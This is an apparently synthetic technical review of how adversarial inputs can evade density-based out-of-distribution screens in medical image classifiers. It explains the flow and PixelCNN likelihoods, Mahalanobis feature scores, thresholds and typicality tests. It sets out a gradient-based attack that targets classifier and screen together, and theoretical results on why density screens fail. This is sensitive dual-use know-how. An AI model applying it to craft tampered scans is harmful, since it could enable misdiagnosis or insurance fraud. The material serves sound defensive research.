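# Adversarial inputs that evade density-based out-of-distribution detection in medical image classifiers

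## How density screens work and what it means to evade them

A medical image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a scan and returns a diagnosis with a score. It returns a diagnosis for any pixel array of the right size, even if the array is not a scan. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to catch inputs from outside the population of images the classifier was trained on. One type of detector, a density screen, uses a statistical model fitted to normal scans to compute the density of each new image, and rejects images whose density is low. Designers mostly intended these screens to catch accidental cases. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered, usually with an optimisation procedure, to get a wrong result. Because the density is computed from the pixels, an attacker can use the same procedure to target the density too.

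### One X-ray, two computations

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses as its running example a classifier that looks for 10 lung conditions in frontal chest X-rays. The network turns the pixels into successive layers of internal activations, or features, and the last layer turns those into a score for each condition. The density screen computes a single number that measures how improbable the image is and compares it with a fixed threshold. If the number is below the threshold, the radiologist sees the classifier's answer. Otherwise, the software withholds the answer, and a person has to look at the film and find out what is wrong.

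An image can be out of distribution for several reasons. It may be a wrist X-ray sent to the chest model by mistake, a blurred film, or a chest film taken from the side. It may also be a good frontal chest film of a patient whose disease never appeared in the training data, which Cao and colleagues treat as a separate reason for screening. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) adds differences between hospitals in equipment settings and processing, so a new scanner can push ordinary patients out of distribution. It also adds differences between groups of patients, so a child's film is out of distribution for a model trained only on adults.

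*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from VUNO, a company that sells medical AI software, describes such mix-ups happening in practice. Photographs of the outer eye and even chest radiographs are reported as entering systems meant for photographs of the retina, where the diagnostic model may still produce probabilities for them. VUNO's remedy is a second classifier, trained on labelled examples of retinal and other images. A density screen, by contrast, needs only normal scans to fit its model, which is much of its appeal, since nobody can collect examples of everything that might go wrong.

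An image may also have been tampered with. Hong and colleagues name malicious attacks, along with input errors, as a common source of images with the wrong modality or body part. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists misdiagnosis and insurance fraud among the possible results of attacks on diagnostic models. Tampering differs from the other cases because the person responsible can alter the film again after the screen rejects it.

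### The probability of an image

There are two broad choices of what to model, the pixels themselves or the classifier's features. A model of the pixels gives an image likelihood, and PixelCNN is the easiest one to follow. van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat an image of $n \times n$ pixels as one long sequence, read row by row, and write its probability with the chain rule:

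$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n^2} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one pixel's value given all the pixels before it, meaning those above it and to its left (*Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders*, 2016). The chain rule is exact, so all the approximation comes from the network that estimates the factors. Masks on the network's filters block information from later pixels, and in PixelCNN each estimate uses only a large but limited neighbourhood of earlier ones. For each pixel, the network assigns probabilities to 256 possible brightness values. The product is therefore a probability rather than a density, but this doesn't affect a screen, which only compares scores.

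A flow takes another route. Kingma and Dhariwal (2018), in *Glow*, train a chain of invertible transformations that carries an image $\mathbf{x}$ to a point $\mathbf{z}$ of the same dimension, where the points follow a simple distribution such as a spherical Gaussian. The density of the image then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p(\mathbf{x}) = \log p(\mathbf{z}) + \log \left| \det \frac{d\mathbf{z}}{d\mathbf{x}} \right|$$

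The first term is the density at the point the image maps to. The second corrects for stretching. In one dimension, the map $z = 2x$ sends a small interval of $x$ to an interval of $z$ twice as long. Both intervals must hold the same probability, so the density at $x$ is twice the density at $z$. The determinant makes the same correction in many dimensions, and Glow uses transformations whose determinants are easy to compute. An image can have a high density either because it maps to a point near the middle of the Gaussian or because its determinant is large.

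In both models the usual score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), minus the logarithm of $p(\mathbf{x})$, so a higher score means a less probable image. Researchers commonly divide it by the number of pixel values and report it in bits per dimension. (Input filters for language models use a related score, perplexity, which is the exponential of the average NLL per token.) A model that had learned nothing and gave all 256 values the same probability would score 8 bits per dimension. Glow scores 3.35 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Each photograph holds 3,072 values, so a typical one has a probability of about $2^{-10{,}300}$. Such a number means little without others to compare it with. Small differences per dimension add up over an image, so lowering the score by a tenth of a bit per dimension makes the whole photograph about $2^{307}$ times more probable.

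In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) give the standard argument for using density to detect foreign images. If the model approximates the true distribution of normal images well enough, images from elsewhere should get a low likelihood. They then show cases where this fails badly. This is partly because, in high dimensions, the region where nearly all samples of a distribution fall, called the typical set, need not include the point of highest density.

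Other generative models only approximate the likelihood or provide a substitute for it. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, and is trained to maximise a lower bound on the log-likelihood. A screen can use that bound as its score, but Cao and colleagues threshold the reconstruction error instead, reasoning that a model trained only on chest X-rays will reconstruct a wrist badly. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images step by step, also provide a bound, and screens built on them can also use reconstruction error. Results about reconstruction error may not hold for likelihood, because an image can be easy to reconstruct and still improbable.

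### The density of features

The second choice is to leave the pixels alone and model what the classifier makes of them. This is cheaper, because the classifier has already done most of the work. Run all the training films through the network, stop at some layer, and average each feature map over the image. Every film is now a vector $\mathbf{z}$ of $M$ numbers. For each class $c$ (say, films with and without fluid around the lungs) compute the mean vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$, and from the scatter around the means a covariance matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$. If the features of a class follow a Gaussian distribution, the log-density of a new film under that class is

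$$\log p(\mathbf{z} \mid c) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c)^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\boldsymbol{\Sigma} \;-\; \tfrac{M}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The first term contains the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the film lies from the class mean relative to the normal scatter. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a film differs from the mean by 5 in both. The first feature adds 25 to the squared distance, while the second adds only 0.25 because deviations of that size are common in it.

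Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, made this score popular. They use a single covariance matrix for all classes, which makes the last two terms of the formula the same for every image and every class. Ranking images by their distance to the nearest class is therefore the same as ranking them by their density under the class that fits best. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) also uses a shared matrix, because there are usually too few examples per class to estimate separate ones. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, give each class its own matrix. The determinant then varies between classes, so the nearest class need not be the one with the highest density, and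 the score is closely related to a density but not quite a log-density.

Lee and colleagues support the assumption that features are Gaussian with a mathematical argument. If the classes were Gaussian with a shared covariance, the probabilities of the classes given the features would take the same softmax form that ordinary classifiers have in their last layer. So, they suggest, the features of a trained classifier might well be Gaussian. This is a reasonable motivation but weak proof, because other distributions lead to softmax as well. Designers who distrust the assumption can fit a mixture of several Gaussians, or a kernel estimate, which puts a small bump of probability on every training example.

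The designer also has to choose the layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas trained a network on chest X-rays that showed no implanted or inserted devices, then measured the distance after every module to test how well the screen detected films with pacemakers. Pacemakers were easiest to detect at one depth and other patterns at other depths. Perhaps more important for an attacker, averaging reduces tens of thousands of pixels to a few hundred numbers, and the screen uses only those numbers, so two films that look nothing alike can have the same feature density.

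### Where to put the threshold

A screen based on any score $s(\mathbf{x})$ needs a threshold $\tau$ and rejects the image when $s(\mathbf{x}) > \tau$. If the designers have examples of foreign images, they can choose the threshold that best separates those images from normal scans, as Cao and colleagues do with validation data of both kinds. If they have only normal scans, they can set $\tau$ at a quantile of the normal scores, which is one of the options that Serrà and colleagues list. For example, they could score a few thousand clean scans and set $\tau$ at the value that 95% of the scores fall below.

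Such a screen is set to reject 5% of clean scans, so a department that takes 1,000 scans a day will have 50 false alarms to review daily, even without an attack. Raising $\tau$ until only 1% of clean scans fail cuts the false alarms to 10 a day, but it also widens the region in which a foreign or altered image gets through. The 5% rate holds only while new clean scans resemble those used to set the threshold, and it may be quite different after a change of scanner.

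Researchers usually report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms for every possible $\tau$, instead of choosing a single threshold. The AUC is the probability that the screen gives a randomly chosen attacked image a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. A lower figure means that attacked images tend to look more normal to the screen than clean ones, which is the aim of an attack on the screen. A typicality test tries to exploit this by rejecting images whose scores are too normal as well as those whose scores are too suspicious.

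A department, though, runs at one threshold. The figure that tells it what it will catch is the true positive rate at a fixed false alarm rate: of the images that ought to raise an alarm, how many do, when 5% of clean scans raise one too? This can differ a lot from the AUC. Lee and colleagues tested their score, without its later refinements, on a classifier of everyday photographs that received pictures of house numbers. The AUC was 93.9%, and the screen caught only 54.5% of the house numbers at a false alarm rate of 5%. With the refinements the AUC went up by about five points and the share caught rose to 96.4%. (Their tables label this figure the true negative rate at 95% true positive rate, because they count normal images as the positives.)

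### Two things an attacker might want

A misclassification attack starts from a genuine scan. For example, an attacker might slightly change the pixels of a film showing a collapsed lung so that the classifier reports a healthy chest. The original film most likely passes the density screen already, and the altered film must still pass. An OOD attack starts from a foreign or meaningless image, such as a wrist X-ray or a square of noise, and the attacker must bring it under the screen's threshold so that the system treats it as an ordinary chest film. A radiologist who opened the file would see at once that it is not a chest, so OOD attacks matter most where nobody opens the file, perhaps in an automated insurance check.

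The two attacks test a screen differently, so its performance against one is little evidence of its performance against the other. A screen could be excellent at rejecting wrist images and useless against a slightly altered chest image, because the altered image still shows a chest.

In both cases the change is normally limited by a perturbation budget, which *Gradient Similarity* (2018) defines as the largest permitted norm of the perturbation. Several norms are in use. Dong and colleagues concentrate on the $L_\infty$ norm, which limits the change to any single pixel. With a budget of 4 grey levels out of 255, every pixel may change at once, but none by more than 4 levels. The budget is meant to keep the altered film looking like the original to a human eye. Its purpose is less obvious for an OOD attack that starts from noise, because there is no original appearance worth preserving, and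 a small budget there mainly makes the attack harder.

### What the attacker knows

White-box access means knowing a model's parameters, which lets the attacker compute how the output responds to every pixel. With black-box access, as *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes it, the attacker can only submit images and see the resulting label or list of probabilities. A system with a screen contains two models, the classifier and the detector, and an attacker may know one but not the other. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) therefore treats knowledge of each as a separate question.

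*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tests detectors against three kinds of attacker, a scheme that has become the usual one. In an oblivious attack, the attacker does not know there is a detector and targets only the classifier. In an adaptive attack with white-box access, the attacker knows the parameters of both models and tries to evade them together. The third kind of attacker knows the type of detector and how its designers trained it, but has neither the detector itself nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a copy, attack it adaptively, and hope that the attack also works against the original detector.

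The phrase "robust to white-box attacks" in an abstract is ambiguous unless it specifies what the attacker had access to. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a recent example on radiological images, concerns a detector that disturbs the input and watches how the predictions change, rather than a density screen. Its conclusion claims unusually high detection rates against white-box attacks and lists the inability to craft an adaptive attack as one of the method's merits. Such an attack may turn out to be impossible, but the claim comes from the people who proposed the defence, and their failure to construct one does not show that none exists.

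### The attack as one optimisation

Let $f$ be the classifier, $\mathbf{x}$ the original image, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ the change to it, and $t$ the label that the attacker wants. A general way to write the adaptive attack is

$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\delta}} \;\; \ell\big(f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}),\, t\big) \;+\; \lambda\, s(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

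where the pixels must also stay within their valid range. The classification term $\ell$ gets small as the classifier moves towards the label $t$. The density term $s$ is the screen's own score, NLL or Mahalanobis distance, and gets small as the image becomes more probable under the screen's model. The budget is $\varepsilon$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about the screen. With $\lambda = 0$ the density term vanishes and what remains is an oblivious attack. Drop the classification term instead, start from a wrist film, and the formula describes an OOD attack on the screen alone.

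The attack succeeds if the classifier outputs $t$ and $s(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) \le \tau$. Lowering the score further below $\tau$ doesn't help, so an efficient attacker penalises only the amount by which $s$ exceeds $\tau$ and uses the rest of the perturbation budget on the classifier. A typicality test accepts only scores within a band, so the attacker penalises scores above and below it.

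The standard way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent. For every pixel, the attacker computes whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the whole expression, then moves it one small step in the direction that lowers it. If a step takes a pixel past the budget, the attacker resets it to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of 4, for example, a pixel that started at grey level 120 can go no higher than 124. The attacker then recomputes the directions, because they have changed, and repeats the process, perhaps a few dozen times or perhaps a thousand. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) puts this search inside a larger problem, in which the attacker looks for the worst change to each image and the defender trains the network to do well even on the changed images.

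The gradient an attacker needs is particularly easy to get from a feature-density screen with a Mahalanobis score. In the refined score of Lee and colleagues, the screen slightly alters each incoming image to reduce its distance to the nearest class, because in-distribution images tend to respond more strongly to this change than out-of-distribution ones. This is the same calculation as a single step of an OOD attack, so anyone who can run the screen with its published refinement already has the code to attack it. With image likelihoods, how easy the gradient is to get depends on the model. A flow like Glow has a gradient everywhere, but PixelCNN in its original form treats the 256 brightness values as separate categories. The part of the score that uses those categories therefore has no gradient with respect to the pixel, and the attacker needs a smooth approximation.

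The same search has also defeated outlier detectors that are not density screens. *RODEO* (2025) includes results on medical images for such detectors, including one trained with ordinary photographs as stand-ins for foreign images. A projected gradient attack cut that detector's score from 69.3 to 0.0 out of 100 on brain MRI and from 61.8 to 1.3 on head CT, though its scores were low even without an attack.

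A density screen can make the attacker's two objectives conflict. At a given pixel, more brightness may improve the classification term but worsen the density term, and $\lambda$ then determines which way the pixel changes. If the two terms rarely conflict, the screen barely hinders the attacker. If they conflict everywhere, there may be no image within the budget that has both the wrong label and an acceptable density, in which case the screen prevents evasion. Projected gradient descent can prove that evasion is possible by finding an image that meets both conditions, but it cannot prove that evasion is impossible, because a search may fail due to a poor $\lambda$, too few steps or a bad starting point.

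## Why a high density does not show that an image is ordinary

The link between an image's density and its normality is weak, even when the model fits the data perfectly and there is no attacker. Any proof that no image can evade the detector would have to rest on that link.

### The typical set

The simplest model of an image is a standard Gaussian, in which every pixel is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has $d = 65{,}536$ of them, and its log-density depends only on its distance from the centre:

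$$\log p(\mathbf{x}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{x}\|^2 - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The density is highest at the centre, where every pixel is 0. If 0 stands for medium grey, the image with the highest density is a blank grey square. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) uses the same example and shows that samples from the model never resemble the grey square. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of its 65,536 squared pixel values, which average 1 each, so it is close to 65,536 and the distance is close to 256. About 95% of samples lie between 254.6 and 257.4 from the centre.

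Samples from the Gaussian rarely land where the density is highest because that region has so little volume. The density at a distance of 128 from the center is about $e^{24{,}576}$ times the density at 256, but the shell at 128 is smaller by a factor of about $e^{45{,}425}$, so a sample is far less likely to land there. Nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell where the falling density and the growing volume balance, which is called the typical set.

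The log-densities of samples have a standard deviation of about 181 nats (the unit of a natural logarithm). The blank square has a log-density 32,768 nats above their average, or 181 standard deviations. A one-sided screen, which rejects only images of low density, therefore accepts it.

Nalisnick and colleagues therefore propose a typicality test. For a single image, it accepts $\mathbf{x}$ only if

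$$\big| -\log p(\mathbf{x}) - H \big| \le \eta$$

where $H$ is the average NLL of normal images and $\eta$ is a tolerance. They estimate $H$ on the training images and set the tolerance with held-out ones. The test rejects the blank square at once. They designed it for batches, though, and a screen that decides on each scan as it arrives has a batch of one.

The two limits of the band need not be equally far from the average. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* describes models of everyday photographs whose log-likelihoods are very skewed. In its illustration, a symmetric band with a 10% false-alarm rate rejects 9.8% of ordinary images for low density and only 0.2% for high density. Cutting 5% from each end instead made only a minor difference in practice. For an attacker, the choice only changes the range of densities an input must fall within to evade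 detection.

Nearly every sample has an average score, but an image with an average score need not look like a sample, so passing the test does not show that an image is ordinary. For example, a flat grey square in which every pixel equals 1 instead of 0 has a squared length of exactly 65,536. Its score is therefore exactly average, and it passes both the test with a tolerance of zero and the one-sided screen. An extra check on mean brightness would catch it, because the mean of a sample has a standard deviation of only 1/256, which puts the flat square 256 standard deviations out. A checkerboard of 1s and −1s has the right mean and the right length, so it passes both checks. Comparing neighbouring pixels would catch the checkerboard, but other patterns could pass that check too.

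Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their test, given enough images, will distinguish a foreign population from the normal one unless the foreign typical set lies inside the model's. Accidental inputs would fall there only by luck, but an attacker can easily construct inputs that do, because the score is a single number. At any point in the typical set, 65,535 of the 65,536 independent directions in image space leave the score unchanged to first order. An attacker who starts from a genuine scan, which already has a typical score, can search all of those directions for a change that produces a wrong diagnosis.

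Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, did something similar with a real model. They trained Glow on small pictures of clothing, so that each picture maps to a point $\mathbf{z}$ of 768 numbers that should follow a standard Gaussian. They then took out-of-distribution images, rescaled each $\mathbf{z}$ to length $\sqrt{768}$, and mapped it back to pixels. The results looked much like the original images, yet their points now lay exactly on the typical shell. This matches only the Gaussian term of the flow's density, since the determinant term can still differ. For the full density, they used a simpler method that needs no gradient. Doubling the contrast of photographs of house numbers gave them about the same distribution of likelihoods as the everyday photographs on which another Glow model had been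 trained.

### Density depends on how the image is stored

Two-sided limits at least repair the blank square. They do nothing about a deeper problem, which shows up with a single pixel. Suppose its brightness $x$ is always positive and has density $p(x) = e^{-x}$. At $x = 0.1$ the density is 0.905 and at $x = 1$ it is 0.368, so the darker value looks more normal. Now let a technician store the logarithm, $y = \ln x$, instead. The change-of-variables formula gives

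$$p(y) = p(x)\left|\frac{dx}{dy}\right| = x\,e^{-x}$$

and the densities become 0.090 and 0.368. The order has reversed, although the pixel is the same and both models are exactly right. A screen on $x$ with a cut-off of 0.5 accepts the dark value and rejects the bright one, while a screen on $y$ with a cut-off of 0.2 does the opposite.

Radiology uses both versions. The signal at an X-ray detector falls off exponentially with the amount of tissue in the way, and processing software usually takes its logarithm. The log-density in the logarithmic version equals the original log-density plus the sum of $\ln x_i$ over all pixels. If one film is half as bright as another at every pixel, switching to logarithms lowers the darker film's score relative to the other's by $65{,}536 \times \ln 2$, or about 45,000 nats, whereas normal scores in the Gaussian example varied by 181.

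Linear rescaling does less harm because it preserves the ranking of images. Going from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1 adds about 363,000 nats to every score, so the detector would accept everything if its designer forgot to reset the threshold. A Mahalanobis distance doesn't change under linear rescaling, because the covariance matrix changes along with the features. Gamma correction and other nonlinear adjustments can reorder images, as the logarithm does. Some software rescales each film by its own contrast, which permanently discards the original contrast. That would defeat Zhang and colleagues' contrast trick, but only because the screen could no longer detect differences in contrast.

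Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, build a general argument on this effect. They argue that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, whether a scan counts as anomalous should not depend on its format. An invertible change of format keeps all the information, so a scan that is anomalous in one format should be anomalous in the other. They prove that density screens violate this principle, because such a change can alter which scans have low density even when the model is perfect.

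They first replace each pixel value with its percentile among the values it could have had, given the earlier pixels. The percentiles come from conditional distributions like those PixelCNN estimates, but for continuous brightness. In the new coordinates every image has density 1, so a chest film and a square of noise have the same density and both pass a typicality test. Next, they show that a change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of images by density. For any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum, there is an invertible change of coordinates in which the density equals that score everywhere. The construction alters one coordinate, stretching it where the density should fall and squeezing it where the density should rise.

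Knowing that the features in a good screen have a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian, does not rule out such manipulation. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They flatten the distribution until it is uniform, then rotate a small region around the midpoint of the two points. A half-turn swaps the points, and the rotation dies away towards the edge of the region. Finally, they undo the flattening. Even if the features of normal films were perfectly Gaussian, as Lee and colleagues hoped, that alone would not determine which films belong near the middle.

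The theorems have limited bearing on attacks because they compare formats, while an attacker usually faces one fixed format and has to change the image. Le Lan and Dinh warn that bad actors could use their construction to manipulate a detector's results without touching the learned model, but this would require control of the software between the scanner and the density screen. The theorems do refute the standard argument for density screens, that a good enough model must give foreign images a low density. Whether it does depends on the format, which the designer has to justify with knowledge about scans and likely anomalies.

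The argument assumes that normal images have a positive density everywhere, however small. It would not apply if chest films and wrist films never overlapped, because a perfect model of chest films would then give every wrist film a density of zero, which stays zero in every format. Le Lan and Dinh report that concurrent work assumed no overlap and concluded that imperfect fitting causes the failures seen in practice. They answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise gives both kinds of image a positive density everywhere. The deep density models in use give positive density to all inputs, so this dispute matters less to anyone buying a screen.

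Another approach is to use a density ratio $p(\mathbf{x})/q(\mathbf{x})$, which compares a model of normal images with a background model $q$. A change of format multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio does not change. With the background $q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-x/2}$ in the single-pixel example, the ratio is 1.90 at $x = 0.1$ and 1.21 at $x = 1$, and putting the pixel value on a logarithmic scale changes neither number. The drawback is that the designer must guess how the anomalies are distributed, which a density screen seemed to avoid. The ratio also does not protect against someone who optimises it directly, and Zhang and colleagues found that even their contrast changes can affect it.

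The argument works differently for models like PixelCNN, which assign probabilities to 256 separate brightness values. Relabelling these values does not change the probabilities. But many scanners record thousands of brightness levels, and whoever reduces them to 256 decides which ones to merge. Le Lan and Dinh point out that such choices change the probabilities in a similar way.

### Models with a density for each diagnosis

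A class-conditional generative model looks more promising against misclassification attacks. It has a separate density for each diagnosis and assigns the diagnosis under which the image is most probable, so one model serves as both classifier and screen. To fool it, an attacker must find an image that is improbable as a healthy chest but fairly probable as a diseased one, or the reverse, which would seem to require a real change to the anatomy.

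*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) proves that even a nearly perfect conditional generative model can be vulnerable to attack. The paper measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average gap in log-density between two distributions, which is zero when they are identical. It constructs data and a model for which the divergence is tiny in both directions, yet an attacker can fool the model on a large share of inputs.

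To put numbers on their construction, suppose again that images have 65,536 dimensions, and that healthy and diseased images are equally common. Nearly all healthy images lie in a thin shell between 1 and 1.01 from the centre, and one in 100,000 lies inside the ball of radius 1. Nearly all diseased images lie between 2 and 3 from the centre, and about one in 10 million lies inside the ball. An image inside the ball therefore has a 99% probability of being healthy.

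The model represents diseased images exactly but makes a small mistake with healthy ones, spreading them evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.01. In so many dimensions, only about $10^{-283}$ of that ball's volume lies within radius 1. The model therefore assigns practically no probability to healthy images there and labels everything inside as diseased with near certainty. Because so few real images lie inside, the mistake hardly affects the average, and both divergences stay below 0.01 nats. But shrinking any healthy image in the shell by 1% moves it within radius 1, where the model labels it diseased. This also raises its density, so a one-sided screen lets it pass. The attack works on almost half of all images.

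The general proposition guarantees an attack on more than a third of samples, for any fit and any perturbation size, if the dimension is high enough. It also guarantees that the attacked image has at least the median density, so Fetaya and colleagues conclude that the attack cannot be detected from the density. This is true of a one-sided threshold, but a typicality test might detect the attack, since the density rises by some 636 nats in the example above. Putting even fewer images inside the ball makes the rise smaller. It can be as small as 5 nats with the model still giving the wrong label a probability of 99%, and a test would need very tight limits to detect that.

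Nobody has shown that scans are arranged like this. Fetaya and colleagues say that their example depends on the geometry of the data and not on how the model learned, and they leave open whether models or data cause the problem in practice. The example would also fail if the model were accurate at every point, and not just on average, because it could not then be so wrong inside the ball. But training maximises the average log-likelihood, so it does not directly control accuracy in such regions.

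Fetaya and colleagues add an argument that applies to ordinary data too. The diagnosis is a very small part of what a density model has to describe. With two equally common diagnoses, a model that ignores them loses at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ nats per image, out of a total in the thousands. If there are ten classes and the model assigns 99.999% probability to the right one, pairing the image with a wrong class lowers the score by only about 14 nats (6 in base-10 logarithms, the figure they give). Scores differ much more than this between one normal image and the next, so a wrong label changes the score very little by comparison.

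### Detection is about as hard as robust classification

The arguments above concern density, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a result about every detector of small changes, whatever score it uses. If computing time doesn't matter, detecting altered images is easier than classifying them correctly by at most a factor of two in the size of the change. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier.

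A classifier with a screen is robust on a scan at distance $\varepsilon$ if it accepts and correctly labels the clean scan, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\varepsilon$. The first condition excludes a screen that rejects everything. By Tramèr's theorem, such a system can be converted into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ on the same scans.

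Suppose the system is robust to changes of up to 4 grey levels per pixel on a film of a collapsed lung, and an attacker changes each pixel by up to 2. The new classifier first runs the old system on the altered film. If the system accepts the film, its label is right, because 2 is within 4. If the system rejects it, the new classifier searches all images within 2 levels of the altered film for one that the system accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always finds an image, because the clean film is within 2 levels and the system accepts it. Any image it finds is at most 2 + 2 = 4 levels from the clean film, so its label is also right. Engineers use the same reasoning for error-correcting codes, where a code that detects a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

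With five possible values per pixel, the search covers about $10^{45{,}800}$ candidates for a 256 by 256 film, and no known method reliably finds an accepted one when the system contains a neural network. So the theorem doesn't provide a classifier that anyone could run. Tramèr argues that it is still informative because the conversion needs no additional training data. The evidence he cites suggests that lack of data limits today's robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. If so, a claim of excellent detection should be as surprising as a claim of excellent robust classification at half the distance.

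He uses this to check published claims. Subtracting a detector's false alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100% gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. For example, 5% false alarms, 10% misses and a 10% error rate on clean scans imply robust accuracy of at least 75%. A paper that reports only an AUC can't be checked this way. Of the 14 detectors he checked, 12 had claims that implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. One was the Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues. Their figures on small everyday photographs imply at least 81% robust accuracy at 20 grey levels, which in turn implies an inefficient classifier with at least 81% at 10 levels. The best known classifier managed 59% at 10 levels.

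The theorem does not establish whether such a claim is false or a breakthrough. Tramèr thinks false is more likely, mainly because most of these detectors were never tested against an adaptive attack, and stronger attacks later broke several of them. Where robustness has been proven, the results for classifiers and detectors are close. The best classifier with proven robustness at 4 levels had 39% accuracy on the same photographs, and a detector with proven robustness at 8 levels had 37%.

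None of the 14 tests used medical images, but the theorem holds for any data and any distance metric. It also works in reverse, so a classifier robust to changes of 2 grey levels gives a detector robust to changes of 4, which rejects a film whenever some image within 2 levels gets a different label. If chest X-rays turned out to be easy to classify robustly under small changes, robust detection would be possible under changes twice as large, but the detector would reject every clean film close to a decision boundary. The theorem doesn't apply to OOD attacks, because a wrist film has no correct chest diagnosis and no clean chest film close by. A screen might therefore reject foreign images robustly without this implying anything about classification. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that replace a patch of the image, since the usual measure of a patch's size isn't a distance metric.

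### Where a guarantee could still come from

None of these results gives the smallest change that would defeat a particular screen on a particular film, so a density screen that works within a small budget remains possible. Zhang and colleagues prove something positive about flows. An invertible model preserves the distance between two populations of images, for many of the usual measures. So if foreign images as a population are far from normal ones, and the model maps normal images close to its Gaussian, it must map the foreign population far from the Gaussian. The guarantee is about populations, and a single film doesn't have a distribution. An attacker who slips one film into a day's work of 1,000 hardly moves the pooled statistics. (Zhang and colleagues extend their method to single images by splitting $\mathbf{z}$ into groups and treating them as a sample, but the theorem doesn't cover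 that step.)

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), which began as *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), contains the most relevant recent theorem. The theorem limits the computing power of both attacker and defender but not how far inputs may be from normal ones, so it covers OOD attacks. For every classification task that is learnable with modest resources, there is either a single attack that fools all defenders with less than roughly the square root of the attacker's computing power, or a single defence that holds up against all attackers with less than roughly the square root of the defender's, or both. A defence holds up if it answers mostly correctly or flags the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from normal ones.

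What counts as "mostly" and "noticeably" depends on the theorem's constants. At one setting, the defence may get up to 54% of its answers wrong, or else its flag rates need only differ by 0.1 percentage points. At another, the errors are at most 25%, but a difference of 0.005 points is enough. Neither result would be much use to a hospital. The theorem also doesn't establish which case applies to chest X-rays, and even if a defence exists, it need not use a density.

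Gluch and colleagues also prove that a defender who computes more after seeing the input can beat every defender who publishes a fixed model. Tramèr's impractical search also uses extra computation after seeing the input. However, the proof by Gluch and colleagues covers specially constructed generation tasks, with many valid answers per question, and relies on cryptographic assumptions, so it doesn't apply to a classifier with ten labels.

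Secrets are another resource, and Gluch and colleagues' definition allows the defence to keep a private string. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector that relies on a secret string of bits. In its two adaptive attacks, the attacker knows the architecture but not the bits, and has to optimise against a guess about them. Detection fell from 97–98% to between 84% and 90% on small photographs, clothing pictures and handwritten characters. Despite the word "Provable" in the title, these figures are measurements against two particular attacks, and they don't cover an attacker who has obtained the bits.

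## How density screens perform on images nobody has tampered with

In 2018, several research groups found that a density model trained on photographs can assign higher density to images from a different dataset than to its own training images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a small version of Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The average negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower when density is higher, was 3.464 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 for house numbers. Over an image's 3,072 pixel values, that gap gives a typical house number about $2^{3{,}300}$ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A screen that rejects only low-density images would let nearly all the house numbers through.

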